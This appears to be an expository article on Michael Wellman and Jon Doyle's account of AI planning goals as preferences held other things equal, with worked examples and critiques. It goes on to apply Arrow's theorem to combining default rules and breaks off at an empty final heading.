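# Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle on Goals as Preferences in Rational AI Agents

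## Goals in planning programs and preferences in decision theory

In artificial intelligence, a goal is a condition that a program tries to make true, such as a block standing on a table or a robot reaching a door. In decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, an agent instead ranks all possible outcomes and picks the action that does best by that ranking. Between 1988 and 1994, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle connected the two ideas. They asked what an agent's ranking must look like for the agent to have a given goal, and how far a list of goals determines what the agent should do.

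Wellman finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988, the year Doyle moved there from Carnegie Mellon University. Wellman (1988), in *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*, thanks Doyle for reading the drafts. Doyle (2000), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a 1988 report on default reasoning (drawing conclusions that stand unless something counts against them) and a 1989 joint paper on the same subject. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, defined goals in terms of preferences, and Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, built a logic on that definition. A 1992 joint paper dealt with modular utility functions, which a designer can assemble from separate parts. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, restated the theory in a more general form.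 Wellman was at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory in Ohio when the 1991 papers appeared and at the University of Michigan by 1994, while Doyle was at MIT throughout.

### What a goal does in a classical planner

Blythe (1999), in *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty*, describes the standard planning problem. The program receives a description of a system's current state, a set of actions, and a description of a set of goal states. It must find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. Two early planners, GPS (1963) and STRIPS (1971), followed this pattern, as did most later ones. Blythe calls planners of this kind "classical planners".

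The hungry monkey was a stock exercise for such programs. Bananas hang from the ceiling, too high for the monkey to reach, and the room contains a box it can push and climb. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, write the puzzle out in the usual way. The program stores facts about where everything is, and each action has three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action deletes and the facts it adds. Climbing the box requires the monkey to be at the box, deletes the monkey's position on the floor, and adds a position at the height of the box. Eating requires the monkey to be where the bananas are, and adds the fact "fed". Given "fed" as its goal, the planner chains together walking to the box, pushing it under the bananas, climbing it and eating. It then stops because the final state satisfies the goal.

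Feldman and Sproull put four boxes in the room. The planner can build a plan around each box, and all four plans end with a fed monkey, so the goal provides no reason to choose a near box over a far one. If some of the boxes are cardboard, which collapses under a monkey, and the monkey cannot tell which, then no plan is certain to work, and a program that searches only for certain success finds none. These are the two gaps that Wellman and Doyle named. A goal cannot rank two plans that both achieve it, and it gives no guidance when no plan can guarantee it. Both gaps arise because every outcome either satisfies the goal's condition or fails it, so a planner with only that condition to go on has to treat all successes alike and all failures alike.

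Wellman had argued in the thesis that robots in the real world will usually have no guaranteed plan, because they know too little about what their actions will do. Wellman considered choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal, but found this insufficient because real objectives can be met to different degrees. The thesis gives the example of a patient with a large abdominal aortic aneurysm, which could rupture and kill. Surgery can repair it, but the patient's coronary and cerebrovascular disease raise the risk of a heart attack or stroke during the operation. The aim is a long life with as little disability as possible. If that aim is replaced by a condition such as "alive in five years", death in the sixth year counts the same as death in the thirtieth. In a thesis proposal the year before, Wellman (1987) had written that planning under uncertainty with competing objectives is impossible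 as long as goals are yes-or-no conditions and each action has one fixed effect.

The monkey is no better off than the patient. Many outcomes satisfy the condition "has bananas". Wellman and Doyle point out that these may differ in how long the monkey took to get the bananas, how many there are, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. So many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A monkey that attends only to bananas may do very badly by its own preferences, and anyone who treats the goal as all it wants will see nothing irrational in its behaviour.

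A chess program has to compare positions in the middle of the game, before anyone has won, and the proper measure is the probability of winning. So even chess, which seems the easiest case for goals because a player either wins or does not, requires more than a goal. Draws also matter, and some games in a tournament matter more than others.

### Preference orders, utility and expected utility

Decision theory begins with a set of outcomes, each a complete description of how things turn out. Wellman and Doyle require this set to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. The agent's preferences are a relation on the set. The agent weakly prefers ω to ω′, written ω ≽ ω′, when it finds ω at least as good as ω′. It strictly prefers ω to ω′, written ω ≻ ω′, when ω ≽ ω′ holds and ω′ ≽ ω does not. If ω ≽ ω′ and ω′ ≽ ω both hold, the agent is indifferent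 between the two outcomes.

The relation has to be a preorder, which means it is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if ω ≽ ω′ and ω′ ≽ ω″, then ω ≽ ω″). It is total if the agent can compare any two outcomes and partial if some pairs have no ranking. Having no ranking is different from indifference. A monkey that has never thought about whether it would rather have a small bunch now or a large bunch tomorrow has not judged the two equally good. Wellman and Doyle follow decision theory in assuming a total order, but Doyle and colleagues drop that assumption. One reason for dropping it, given in Doyle's *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), is that people who meet a situation they have never considered often have no preference about it yet, and do not think themselves irrational for that.

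A utility function attaches a number u(ω) to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers and equally good ones get equal numbers. If the agent knows exactly what each plan will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters, and any other set of numbers in the same order would do as well. Doyle remarks that an outcome with utility 10 on such a scale is no more "twice as good" as one with utility 5 than the tenth smallest person in a room is twice as tall as the fifth smallest. Uncertainty demands more. The agent must then weigh a good chance of one outcome against a small chance of another, so the sizes of the differences have to mean something. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

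EU(*a*) = Σ p(ω | *a*) · u(ω)

A rational agent chooses an action that maximizes this sum. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Blythe gives the example of someone who is moving house and wants the kitchen china in the new apartment, unbroken. Moving all of it safely is worth 10, moving half of it safely is worth 6, any breakage is worth −100, and any other outcome is worth 0. One plan is to load the china into the car and drive, which breaks something with probability 0.3. The other is to pack the china first, which cuts the risk to 0.05, but there is only enough packing material for half of it.

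| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Load and drive | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) | −23 |
| Pack half, then drive | 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−100) | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | | 0 |

Packing half is narrowly the best option, and driving off with loose china is far worse than staying put. But if the goal is "all the china in the new apartment, unbroken", packing half has no chance of achieving it, while driving with loose china has a 70 percent chance. A planner that maximised the probability of reaching the goal would therefore choose the worst of the three options.

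Feldman and Sproull apply the same arithmetic to the monkey. They give a meal a value of 200 and subtract for effort: 13 for walking to a certain box, 36 for pushing it, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating. If the box holds, the monkey gains 126. If it collapses, the monkey gets no meal and loses 69. With an 80 percent chance that the box is wooden, the expected utility is 87. Another box that takes more effort to use becomes the better choice once its chance of being wooden is more than 11 percentage points higher. Classical planners could not represent this tradeoff between effort and reliability.

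### Why planners kept their goals

Planners did not simply replace goals with utilities, partly because utilities are laborious to state. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million outcomes, and decision theory assumes a preference between any two. Doyle observes that for many realistic problems most of the probabilities and preferences are unavailable, and that those available may contradict one another. Doyle and Wellman add that the relevant criteria change from one problem to the next, so nobody can write a single ranking that works for every problem.

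Computation is the other obstacle. The number of outcomes a single plan might lead to can grow exponentially with its length, according to Blythe, so even evaluating one plan may take too much computation. The plans also have to come from somewhere. Decision analysts, who advise hospitals and firms on hard choices, compare a few options they have picked by hand. A planning program has to deal with every sequence of actions its language allows, and most of those are nonsense. Expected utility theory provides a way to grade finished plans but no method for constructing them.

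Goals help with this by giving the program something to work back from and a test for when to stop. A planner can quit as soon as it finds a plan guaranteed to reach its goal, without looking at any others. To know that a plan has the highest expected utility, however, a program needs to know something about all the alternatives. Wellman concedes this advantage of goals, and any proposal to do away with them has to provide a substitute for it.

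In practice, planners kept the goal and added a score. STRIPS used the number of actions in a plan to guide its search, and game-playing programs rated board positions. Drew McDermott's planner NASL had special rules for choosing between ways of carrying out a task. Wellman and Doyle accept that such devices can improve a program's choices, but they object that nobody can tell whether a score is good, because nothing independent of the score specifies what the agent is trying to achieve.

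Awarding a fixed number of points for each goal can give a bad plan too much credit. Blythe notes that the china problem has two goals, china in the new apartment and china unbroken, and that a plan which delivers a box of shards should not get half the points. Feldman and Sproull's utilities had a milder version of this problem. They simply added up the costs of the steps and the value of the result, and Feldman and Sproull acknowledged that this cannot represent an agent that dislikes risk.

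Herbert Simon had proposed a more principled solution in 1955. He objected that decision theory ignores the effort of deciding, and suggested that agents "satisfice" by setting an aspiration level, a standard that counts as good enough, and taking an option that meets it. On this view, a goal is a threshold on utility. The china mover might accept any plan with at least a 90 percent chance of getting everything there intact.

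Wellman and Doyle accept Simon's point that bounded agents need procedures that take less effort, but they keep utility theory as the account of the agent's objectives and the standard for judging those procedures. A threshold has to be a threshold on something, and the underlying preferences make one aspiration level more sensible than another. This seems a fair reply, because the standard does not require the agent to calculate anything. Doyle distinguishes choices that are in fact the best available from choices that an agent has calculated to be the best, and expects designers of AI systems to aim mostly for the first kind, which takes less effort. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may choose well without comparing any options.

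### Desire, commitment and the central thesis

When a planner adopts "has bananas" as a goal, it expresses a desire by marking the condition as desirable, and an intention by committing itself to bringing the condition about. It is possible to desire something without intending it. Someone may want to spend August in Norway and also want to spend it in Greece, but can sensibly intend only one. Wellman and Doyle deal only with desire, and refer readers interested in intention to work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque.

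The restriction limits their theory, because Wellman and Doyle themselves say that much of the practical value of goals comes from commitment. An agent that has committed to getting the bananas can stop comparing futures with bananas to futures without them, which leaves it with a smaller problem and a more structured search. A theory of desire alone cannot explain when an agent should make such a commitment.

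Wellman and Doyle argue that relative preference over the possible results of a plan is the fundamental concept, and that goals are a computationally useful approximation to it. This reverses the usual order, in which a planner started with a goal and then used a score to choose among the plans that achieved it. The idea began in Wellman's thesis. Its program, SUDO-Planner, used a preference order instead of a goal condition for the aneurysm patient. It also used information about the direction of effects, such as that larger aneurysms rupture more often and that worse coronary disease makes the operation more dangerous. From this it could prove that certain strategies were not worth considering, such as operating if and only if a test reveals severe coronary disease. It left the real tradeoffs to other methods. The program counted a condition as desirable if it increased utility.

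Wellman and Doyle define a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite when all else is equal, and they present this definition as a formal version of that method. A designer can use the definition to check by proof whether any operation that planners perform on goals, such as splitting one goal into several subgoals, still produces things the agent prefers.

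## How a goal is defined as a preference, other things equal

### Why success cannot always beat failure

The simplest way to turn a goal into a preference is to rank every outcome that satisfies the condition at least as high as every outcome that doesn't. This definition doesn't work when an agent has two goals. Doyle and Wellman give the example of someone who prefers well-paid jobs to badly paid ones, and jobs with short hours to jobs with long hours. Under this definition, the preference for pay makes a well-paid job with long hours at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, while the preference for short hours makes the second job at least as good as the first. Both can be true only if the person is indifferent between the two jobs, so they can't also prefer the money to the free time.

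Doyle and colleagues had proved the general result in 1991 and called it "no tradeoffs". It applies to an agent with several goals, any two of which are logically independent, meaning that each can be achieved or not whatever happens to the other. If the agent ranks every outcome that achieves a given goal at least as high as every outcome that doesn't, there are only three grades of outcome: those that achieve all the goals, some of them, or none. All outcomes in the middle grade are equally good, so an agent with ten goals has to be indifferent between achieving nine of them and achieving one. Differences unrelated to the goals don't matter within this grade either. If the goals are good pay and short hours, two well-paid jobs with long hours both tie with the same badly paid job with short hours, so they tie with each other, even if one is fascinating and the other dangerous.

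With a single goal, the simple reading is at least coherent, and planners can use it. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe an agent that cares only about reaching a goal and about cost. Its utility falls as cost rises, but only within fixed limits, and reaching the goal adds a bonus larger than the distance between those limits. The agent therefore prefers every success to every failure, whatever the cost. It still maximizes expected utility, so it can risk failure to reduce cost. If the bonus is only slightly larger than that distance, the agent may give up a certain but costly success for a low-cost plan that works little more than half the time. The simple reading works here only because everything apart from the goal is combined into one cost with a limited effect on utility. A second goal with the same priority would bring back the job seeker's problem.

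### Framings and the definition

Wellman and Doyle avoid the problem by comparing only outcomes that agree in every other respect. For this they need an exact meaning for "every other respect", and they take one from analytic geometry, where a point is a list of coordinates. A framing φ describes each outcome by a list of attribute values:

φ : Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Here Ω is the set of outcomes and each Aᵢ is the set of values that attribute *i* can take. Two different outcomes never share a list of attribute values, so a framing loses no information. A framing is exact if every possible list describes some outcome. Pay and hours give an exact framing of four kinds of job if all four combinations exist.

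To test whether a condition γ is a goal, take a framing with one attribute for whether γ holds. The remaining attributes together form the residual. Then γ is a goal in that framing if, for every value *b* of the residual,

(γ, *b*) ≽ (¬γ, *b*)

whenever both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if, in addition, its opposite ¬γ is not a goal, which means that the agent strictly prefers γ for at least one value of the residual. The job seeker can now have both goals and still rank the two middling jobs either way, because those jobs differ in two attributes and the definition does not compare them.

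Achieving a goal may make no difference to the agent in some circumstances, but it never makes the outcome worse when everything else stays the same. This condition is close to preferential independence in multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with outcomes described by several attributes. An attribute is preferentially independent if the agent ranks its values in the same way whatever values the other attributes take. The definition of a goal is slightly less demanding. For someone who prefers to carry an umbrella in the rain and does not care either way in dry weather, carrying one is a goal, but the attribute is not preferentially independent because the strict preference holds only in the rain.

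### When wearing a raincoat is a goal

Whether a condition is a goal can depend on the framing. Wellman and Doyle show this with three statements: "I am wearing a raincoat," "I am out in the rain," and "my dog has no fleas." Other things equal, the speaker prefers a dog without fleas and prefers to be out of the rain. The speaker also prefers to wear the raincoat when in the rain and to leave it off otherwise. For a given state of the dog, these preferences rank the four combinations of coat and rain as shown in the table below.

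In the natural framing, which has one attribute for each statement, staying out of the rain and having a flea-free dog are both goals. Neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because wearing it makes things better in the rain and worse out of it.

Now replace the attribute for rain with two others: "coat on and out of the rain" and "coat off and out of the rain".

| Rank | Outcome | Coat on | Coat on and out of the rain | Coat off and out of the rain |
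|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of the rain, no coat | no | no | yes |
| 2 | Out of the rain, coat | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | In the rain, coat | yes | no | no |
| 4 | In the rain, no coat | no | no | no |

Comparing coat with no coat, other things equal, now requires two rows that differ in the "coat on" column and agree in the last two columns. Only the bottom two rows do. Wearing the coat is better in those rows, so it is a goal in this framing, although the speaker's preferences have not changed. If the extra attributes are instead "coat on and in the rain" and "coat off and in the rain", only the top two rows can be compared, and leaving the coat off becomes a goal.

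Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 generalizes this. If neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal in some framing, then either the agent is indifferent about the condition in every framing, or the condition is a strict goal in one framing and its opposite is a strict goal in another. Neither of those two framings needs a redundant attribute, meaning one whose value the other attributes determine.

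Proposition 1 describes when a goal in one framing is also a goal in another. Framing A subsumes framing B if any two outcomes with the same residual in B also have the same residual in A. A then allows every comparison that B allows, and perhaps more, so a goal in A is also a goal in B. If a condition is a strict goal in B, its opposite cannot be a goal in A. The natural framing of the raincoat example subsumes both of the odd ones.

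Wellman and Doyle add that an exact framing subsumes all others, so that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. This claim is too strong. Their own example provides a counterexample if we keep the attributes for the coat and the fleas but replace the one for rain with "either the dog has fleas or I am out in the rain, but not both". This framing is also exact, since the fleas and the new attribute together determine whether the owner is out in the rain. But changing the fleas while holding the new attribute fixed also changes whether the owner is out in the rain. One comparison is therefore between a flea-free dog with its owner in the rain and a flea-ridden dog with its owner out of the rain. An owner who minds rain more than fleas prefers the second, so a flea-free dog is not a goal in this framing. Proposition 1 still holds, because neither framing subsumes the other.

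The definition must therefore start from a sensible choice of attributes, which the preference order doesn't provide. In 1994 Doyle and Wellman replaced framings with a more general method, but the designer still has to choose, now by stating directly which outcomes count as alike for a given comparison.

Wellman and Doyle suggest ways to handle a condition that is sometimes good and sometimes bad, such as wearing a raincoat. A designer can build the circumstances into the goal. "If I am in the rain, I am wearing a coat" is a goal in a suitable framing, because the only outcome that violates it is the worst one. The designer can also look for a deeper goal that explains the preference, such as "I am dry". This probably comes closest to what the person wants, but it does not explain why they take the coat off in good weather. Explaining that requires a further goal, such as comfort.

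The third repair is to make the goal conditional by considering only outcomes in which it rains. Wearing the coat is then a goal in the natural framing. The restriction must be chosen carefully, because Doyle and colleagues proved that if a condition is not a goal, some restriction on the outcomes makes its opposite a strict goal. Their proof discards every outcome except two that kept the original condition from being a goal. A conditional goal is useful only if the restriction describes a situation the agent might be in.

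### How little a list of goals settles

A designer can also use the definition in reverse, to work out which preferences follow from a set of goals. One outcome is goal-preferred to another if the two have the same residual and the first satisfies every goal that the second satisfies. Suppose the job seeker's two goals are high pay and short hours. The goal about hours makes a well-paid job with short hours preferable to a well-paid job with long hours. The goal about pay makes the second job preferable to a badly paid job with long hours. The first job is therefore preferable to the third.

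In an exact framing, one outcome is goal-preferred to another if and only if every preference order that fits the goals ranks it at least as high (Proposition 3). For any other pair, some agents with these goals will prefer one outcome and some the other.

Wellman and Doyle call the resulting order extremely incomplete but do not count the comparisons. For an exact framing and one fixed value of the residual, *m* goals give 3ᵐ − 2ᵐ comparable pairs of outcomes. In a comparable pair, each goal holds in both outcomes, in neither, or only in the better one, which gives 3ᵐ possibilities. The two outcomes are identical in 2ᵐ of these, one for each combination of success and failure, so those are subtracted.

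| Goals | Combinations | Pairs | Comparable pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 211 | 43% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |

Even these figures overstate the share of outcome pairs that goals can rank, because outcomes with different residuals are never comparable. If the residual has ten possible values, two goals give 40 outcomes and 780 pairs, of which only 50 are comparable.

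Real plans nearly always differ in something besides the goals. If effort is one of the other things held equal, the monkey's goal still does not determine a ranking of a near box above a far one. Wellman and Doyle suggest extending the definition to quantities such as cost, where less is better, other things equal. That would rank the near box first if the boxes were otherwise alike, but it would not settle the tradeoff between effort and reliability. In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Wellman and Doyle (1992) therefore treat goal conditions as insufficient for resolving such tradeoffs.

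Gaps in the set of outcomes remove still more comparisons. Doyle and Wellman imagine five individuals: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. If taller is better and thinner is better, the short, fat person should surely rank last. But nobody else is short or fat, so this person can't be compared with anyone, other things equal. Adding an imaginary short, trim person solves the problem, since the medium, trim person is preferred to the imaginary one, who is preferred to the short, fat person.

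Achieving a goal can also leave the agent worse off, because the definition holds everything else fixed, while actions usually change several things at once. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, the computer scientists Haddawy and Hanks (1998) describe a truck that should be at a depot by noon and should also be clean, but the only road is muddy and the depot has nowhere to wash it. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10, a clean truck is worth 15, and the drive has an 80 percent chance of dirtying the truck. The trip gains 10 and loses 12 on average, so it achieves a goal but lowers expected utility by 2. Being at the depot is still a goal, because the agent would rather have a clean truck there than a clean truck elsewhere, and a dirty truck there than a dirty truck elsewhere.

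### Splitting and joining goals

Planners routinely break a goal such as "p and q" into two subgoals, p and q, and work on each separately. Doyle and colleagues consider an agent with this ranking, from best to worst: both p and q, neither, p alone, q alone. The conjunction is a goal because the agent prefers having both to any other outcome. But neither p nor q is a goal by itself, because when one is false the agent prefers the other to be false too.

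A family moving house could easily have this ranking, with p as selling the old house and q as buying a new one. Doing both is best, and staying put comes second. Selling without buying leaves them without a home, and buying without selling leaves them with two mortgages, which they might find worse. A planner that treats the sale and the purchase as separate goals will count doing only one as partial success, even though the family would rather do neither.

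An agent can also have "p or q" as a goal without having p as a goal. For example, a traveller wants a train ticket or a plane ticket, and would rather have both than neither. But once the traveller has the plane ticket, the train ticket is a waste of money. So the traveller doesn't prefer having a train ticket, other things equal, and having one is not a goal.

Conversely, in the logic of Doyle and colleagues, two goals joined by "and" form a single goal if they concern separate matters and each is a definite list of basic facts or their negations. The job seeker's goals meet both conditions. A single comparison ranks a well-paid job with short hours above any job that lacks one of these advantages, and two comparisons in a row rank it above a job that lacks both.

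The list must be definite because a vaguer goal can be satisfied in better and worse ways. Suppose a diner wants coffee and a dessert, which may be cake or fruit. "Dessert and coffee" need not be a goal, because the diner may prefer cake without coffee to fruit with it. Goals joined with "or" need only concern separate matters, as they do here, where having any dessert or any coffee is at least as good as having neither.

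Wellman and Doyle are more cautious in the AAAI paper, because there the result also depends on the framing. They warn that two conditions may both be goals in an exact framing while their conjunction is not a goal in some other framing. This can happen when a framing ties the conjunction to something else the agent cares about more, as the attribute in the earlier example tied fleas to rain.

Other framings make conjunctions into goals too easily. By Proposition 4, if γ is a goal, then "γ and γ′" is a goal in a certain framing for any condition γ′, including a bad one. That framing holds γ′ fixed, so the only comparison is between having γ and lacking it when γ′ is true. If the monkey has bananas as a goal, then "has bananas and has a broken leg" is also a goal in such a framing, since a monkey with a broken leg is better off with bananas than without. Calling something a goal therefore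 doesn't tell us much unless we know what the framing holds fixed.

Doyle and Wellman argue that a planner that splits goals either risks acting against the agent's preferences or tacitly assumes something new about them. A designer who splits "sell and buy" should know that the split assumes each half is worth having alone. They do not want planners to stop splitting goals, since it is often still a useful way to start a search.

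### Haddawy and Hanks's alternative

In a 1990 paper, Haddawy and Hanks asked when a planner that maximizes its chance of reaching a goal also maximizes expected utility. They showed that this is guaranteed only if utility has just two values, a high one for every success and a low one for every failure. Suppose instead that one successful outcome is better than another. One plan is certain to bring the worse success, and a second plan will almost certainly bring the better one but otherwise fails. The first plan has the higher chance of reaching the goal, but the second has the higher expected utility if its risk of failure is small enough.

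Their solution at that time was to let the values of successes and failures vary within stated bounds. Suppose every success is worth between 90 and 100 and every failure between 0 and 10. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success then has an expected utility of at least 81, while a plan with a 70 percent chance has at most 73. A planner can choose the first without examining either plan's other effects.

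Wellman and Doyle objected that when an agent has several goals, differences in other respects can make any fixed utility bounds for one goal fail. If an agent has ten goals and each adds 10 to its utility, outcomes that achieve the first goal are worth from 10 to 100, and outcomes that miss it are worth from 0 to 90. Knowing that one plan achieves the first goal and another misses it therefore does not show which plan is better. The first goal still counts as a goal under Wellman and Doyle's definition, because it adds 10 whatever else happens. Their objection is sound, but their own account does not show which of the two plans is better either, unless one achieves everything the other does.

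In the 1998 paper, Haddawy and Hanks gave each goal its own utility function, which allows for partial success. If the goal is to have a block on a red block, putting it on a red block might score 1 and putting it on a block of another colour 0.7. The agent's overall utility combines these scores with a separate score for resources such as fuel, using weights that express how much of one the agent would give up for another. A planner can then bound each score separately, so other goals no longer widen the bounds on a given goal's score. This largely answers Wellman and Doyle's objection, but the designer has to supply all the functions and weights. The agent's attitude to gambles on one goal also must not depend on how far it achieves the others.

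Haddawy and Hanks keep interacting conditions inside a single goal. If a truck must be both loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., achieving only one of the two scores nothing, so they don't make "loaded" and "fuelled" separate top-level goals. This is a practical way to avoid splitting a goal whose parts are worthless alone.

By 1994 Doyle and Wellman described their approach and that of Haddawy and Hanks as complementary. Their own does not specify the exact form of the utility function, and they accepted that it may therefore provide weaker information about preferences. Haddawy and Hanks assume that achieving a goal more fully is better, other things equal, and refer readers to Wellman and Doyle's definition for a more general version of that principle.

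## Why no general rule can combine all preferences about what to believe

A list of goals rarely determines which outcome is best, because goals leave most tradeoffs open. The same difficulty arises for beliefs when an agent reasons with default rules. In a standard puzzle called the Nixon diamond, the rules are that Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, but Richard Nixon was both. Programs often settle such conflicts by following the more specific rule, so that "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly", but neither rule is more specific here because neither group contains the other. A "credulous" program picks one conclusion, while a "skeptical" program draws neither.

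### Default rules as preferences about belief

Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, treated adopting a default as a decision with advantages and drawbacks. A driver can check the engine before packing the car, or assume the engine works. If the check takes 20 minutes, and packing and trying the ignition take 2, the assumption saves time on average if the engine has more than a 10 percent chance of working. An assumption can be useful even when it is probably false. A visitor to an army base who can't read insignia is better off addressing a soldier as a colonel, because the soldier will be flattered by the mistake and help.

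On this view, conflicting defaults are conflicting preferences about what to believe, and an agent reconciling them faces the same formal problem as a committee. Doyle therefore suspected that Kenneth Arrow's theorem about group decisions would rule out a universal theory of defaults. But he offered no proof, since principles that are reasonable for groups of people might not be reasonable for a single mind.

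The proof needed a common form for the many existing default theories, and Yoav Shoham had supplied one. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every model of them, where a model is a complete way things could be. Shoham added a preference order over models and kept only the conclusions true in all the most preferred models of the premises. One theory ranks models higher if they have fewer abnormal things in them, and another ranks them higher if less is known in them about the history of events. In this form, default theories differ only in their preference orders.

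Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, used models that also describe what the agent believes, which let them write a single default rule as a ranking. Take the rule "if Nixon is a Quaker, conclude that he is a pacifist unless there is information against it". It sorts states of belief into three levels:

| Level | State of belief |
|---|---|
| Best | The agent doesn't believe that Nixon is a Quaker, or believes that he is a Quaker and a pacifist |
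| Middle | The agent believes that he is a Quaker and not a pacifist |
| Worst | The agent believes that he is a Quaker and has no view about his pacifism |

The middle level allows for exceptions. The ranking is total because every state belongs to one of the levels. If an agent knows that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, the two rules rank different views first, but both rank having no view last.

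This translation doesn't reproduce default logic exactly. Suppose the rule is "if Tweety is a bird, and nothing indicates that it is ill, conclude that it flies", and the agent learns that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. The agent can no longer achieve the best level, and the middle one requires it to believe that Tweety is ill. The preference reading therefore leads the agent to conclude that Tweety is ill, which default logic does not.

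### Five conditions for combining criteria

Many criteria besides individual defaults can guide belief, and they conflict too. To predict whether the New York Mets will win today, a statistician could use only past games at home with the same pitcher and the same first baseman. That is the most specific evidence, but there may be too few such games for a reliable estimate. Doyle and Wellman argued that designers cannot find and settle all these conflicts beforehand, especially as new criteria keep appearing. They therefore asked whether an aggregation policy, a general rule that turns any set of preference orders into one overall order, could do it rationally. They adapted five conditions from Arrow:

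1. **Collective rationality.** The policy accepts any set of criteria, each of them a preorder, and always produces a preorder.
2. **Unanimity.** If some criterion ranks one model strictly above another and no criterion ranks them the opposite way, the overall order also ranks the first strictly above the second.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall comparison of two models depends only on how the criteria compare those two.
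4. **No dictator.** No criterion gets its way whatever the others are.
5. **Conflict resolution.** If any criterion compares two models, the overall order compares them too, although it may declare a tie.

The dictator condition needs a correction. Doyle and Wellman define a dictator as a criterion whose weak preferences always carry over to the overall order. Suppose one criterion is indifferent between two models and another strictly prefers the first. Unanimity then requires the overall order to strictly prefer the first, so the indifferent criterion's weak preference for the second does not carry over. Any criterion can be in this position when there are at least two, so unanimity alone rules out dictators under this definition. Even a rule that always follows one criterion and consults the others only to break its ties would count as non-dictatorial. Arrow defines a dictator as a criterion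 whose strict preferences always prevail. The theorems need this version, under which the tie-breaking rule does have a dictator.

### Majority rule and Arrow's theorem

Majority rule treats all criteria equally, but it can fail with only three criteria and three models. Imagine an expert system that stores the opinions of three physicians, who rank three diagnoses for the same patient:

| Physician | Best | Second | Worst |
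|---|---|---|---|
| A | flu | malaria | typhoid |
| B | malaria | typhoid | flu |
| C | typhoid | flu | malaria |

A and C prefer flu to malaria, A and B prefer malaria to typhoid, and B and C prefer typhoid to flu. The majority preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive and no diagnosis is best. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century.

Theorem 1 is Arrow's theorem applied to models. If there are at least three models and all orders are total, no policy satisfies the first four conditions. The physicians can also illustrate the proof. A group is decisive if the overall order adopts every strict preference its members share. Unanimity makes the group of all three decisive. If A and B together are also decisive, the overall order must rank malaria above typhoid, because they both do. Since the order is total, it must also compare flu with typhoid.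 If it ranks flu higher, A has prevailed against both colleagues. Otherwise, typhoid is at least as good as flu, so malaria is better than flu by transitivity, and B has prevailed against both colleagues.

Anyone who prevails against everyone else on one pair prevails on every pair. If A prevails in ranking flu as more likely than typhoid, and everyone ranks typhoid as more likely than malaria, then flu must rank above malaria overall, even if B and C think the opposite. By independence, views about typhoid can't affect that comparison, so A always prevails on flu over malaria. Repeating the argument covers the remaining pairs. The same steps reduce any larger decisive group to a single member, a dictator.

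Default rules always have the three-level form, so they might have been too simple to cause this trouble. Theorem 2 shows that they are not. Take six unrelated propositions, R₁ to R₆, and for each the rule "believe it unless there is information against it". Each rule ranks believing its proposition first, denying it second and having no view last. Doyle and Wellman construct three classes of belief state, here called X, Y and Z, with these attitudes:

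| Rule about | X | Y | Z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | no view | denies | believes | Z, Y, X |
| R₂ | no view | believes | denies | Y, Z, X |
| R₃ | believes | no view | denies | X, Z, Y |
| R₄ | denies | no view | believes | Z, X, Y |
| R₅ | believes | denies | no view | X, Y, Z |
| R₆ | denies | believes | no view | Y, X, Z |

The last column contains all six possible strict orders of three things. If the agent's firm knowledge leaves only these classes open, a policy for default rules must handle every strict disagreement that Arrow's theorem requires. Restricting the criteria to ordinary defaults therefore does not avoid the theorem.

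### Criteria that leave some pairs unranked

Many criteria are partial. A preference for the more specific rule, for instance, does not rank the Quaker rule against the Republican one. Theorem 3 shows that with at least three models, no policy for partial orders meets all five conditions. Doyle and Wellman prove this by observing that Arrow's argument requires the overall order to compare two models only when some criterion does, which conflict resolution guarantees. By Corollary 4, if a policy satisfies the first three conditions and resolves every conflict within some set of at least three models, one criterion dictates over that set. The corollary excludes sets of two because majority rule works well for them.

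Theorem 3 is true, but it has a simpler explanation that weakens the corollary. Suppose three physicians each have only one preference: A ranks flu above malaria, B ranks malaria above typhoid, and C ranks typhoid above flu. No physician disagrees with another's ranking, so unanimity requires the overall order to adopt all three, and they form a cycle. Collective rationality and unanimity therefore contradict each other whenever there are three or more partial criteria, with or without a dictator, so no policy can then satisfy the corollary's assumptions.

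The contradiction disappears if unanimity applies only where all the criteria share the same strict preference. Arrow's theorem still applies whenever all the criteria rank all the models, because resolving conflicts then makes the overall order total. The corollary also holds for policies restricted to such criteria, which include default rules in their three-level form. Doyle and Wellman's tradeoff therefore still applies to default rules. A policy that meets the other conditions can resolve all conflicts among three or more models only by letting one criterion override all the others.

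### Fixed priorities and separate domains

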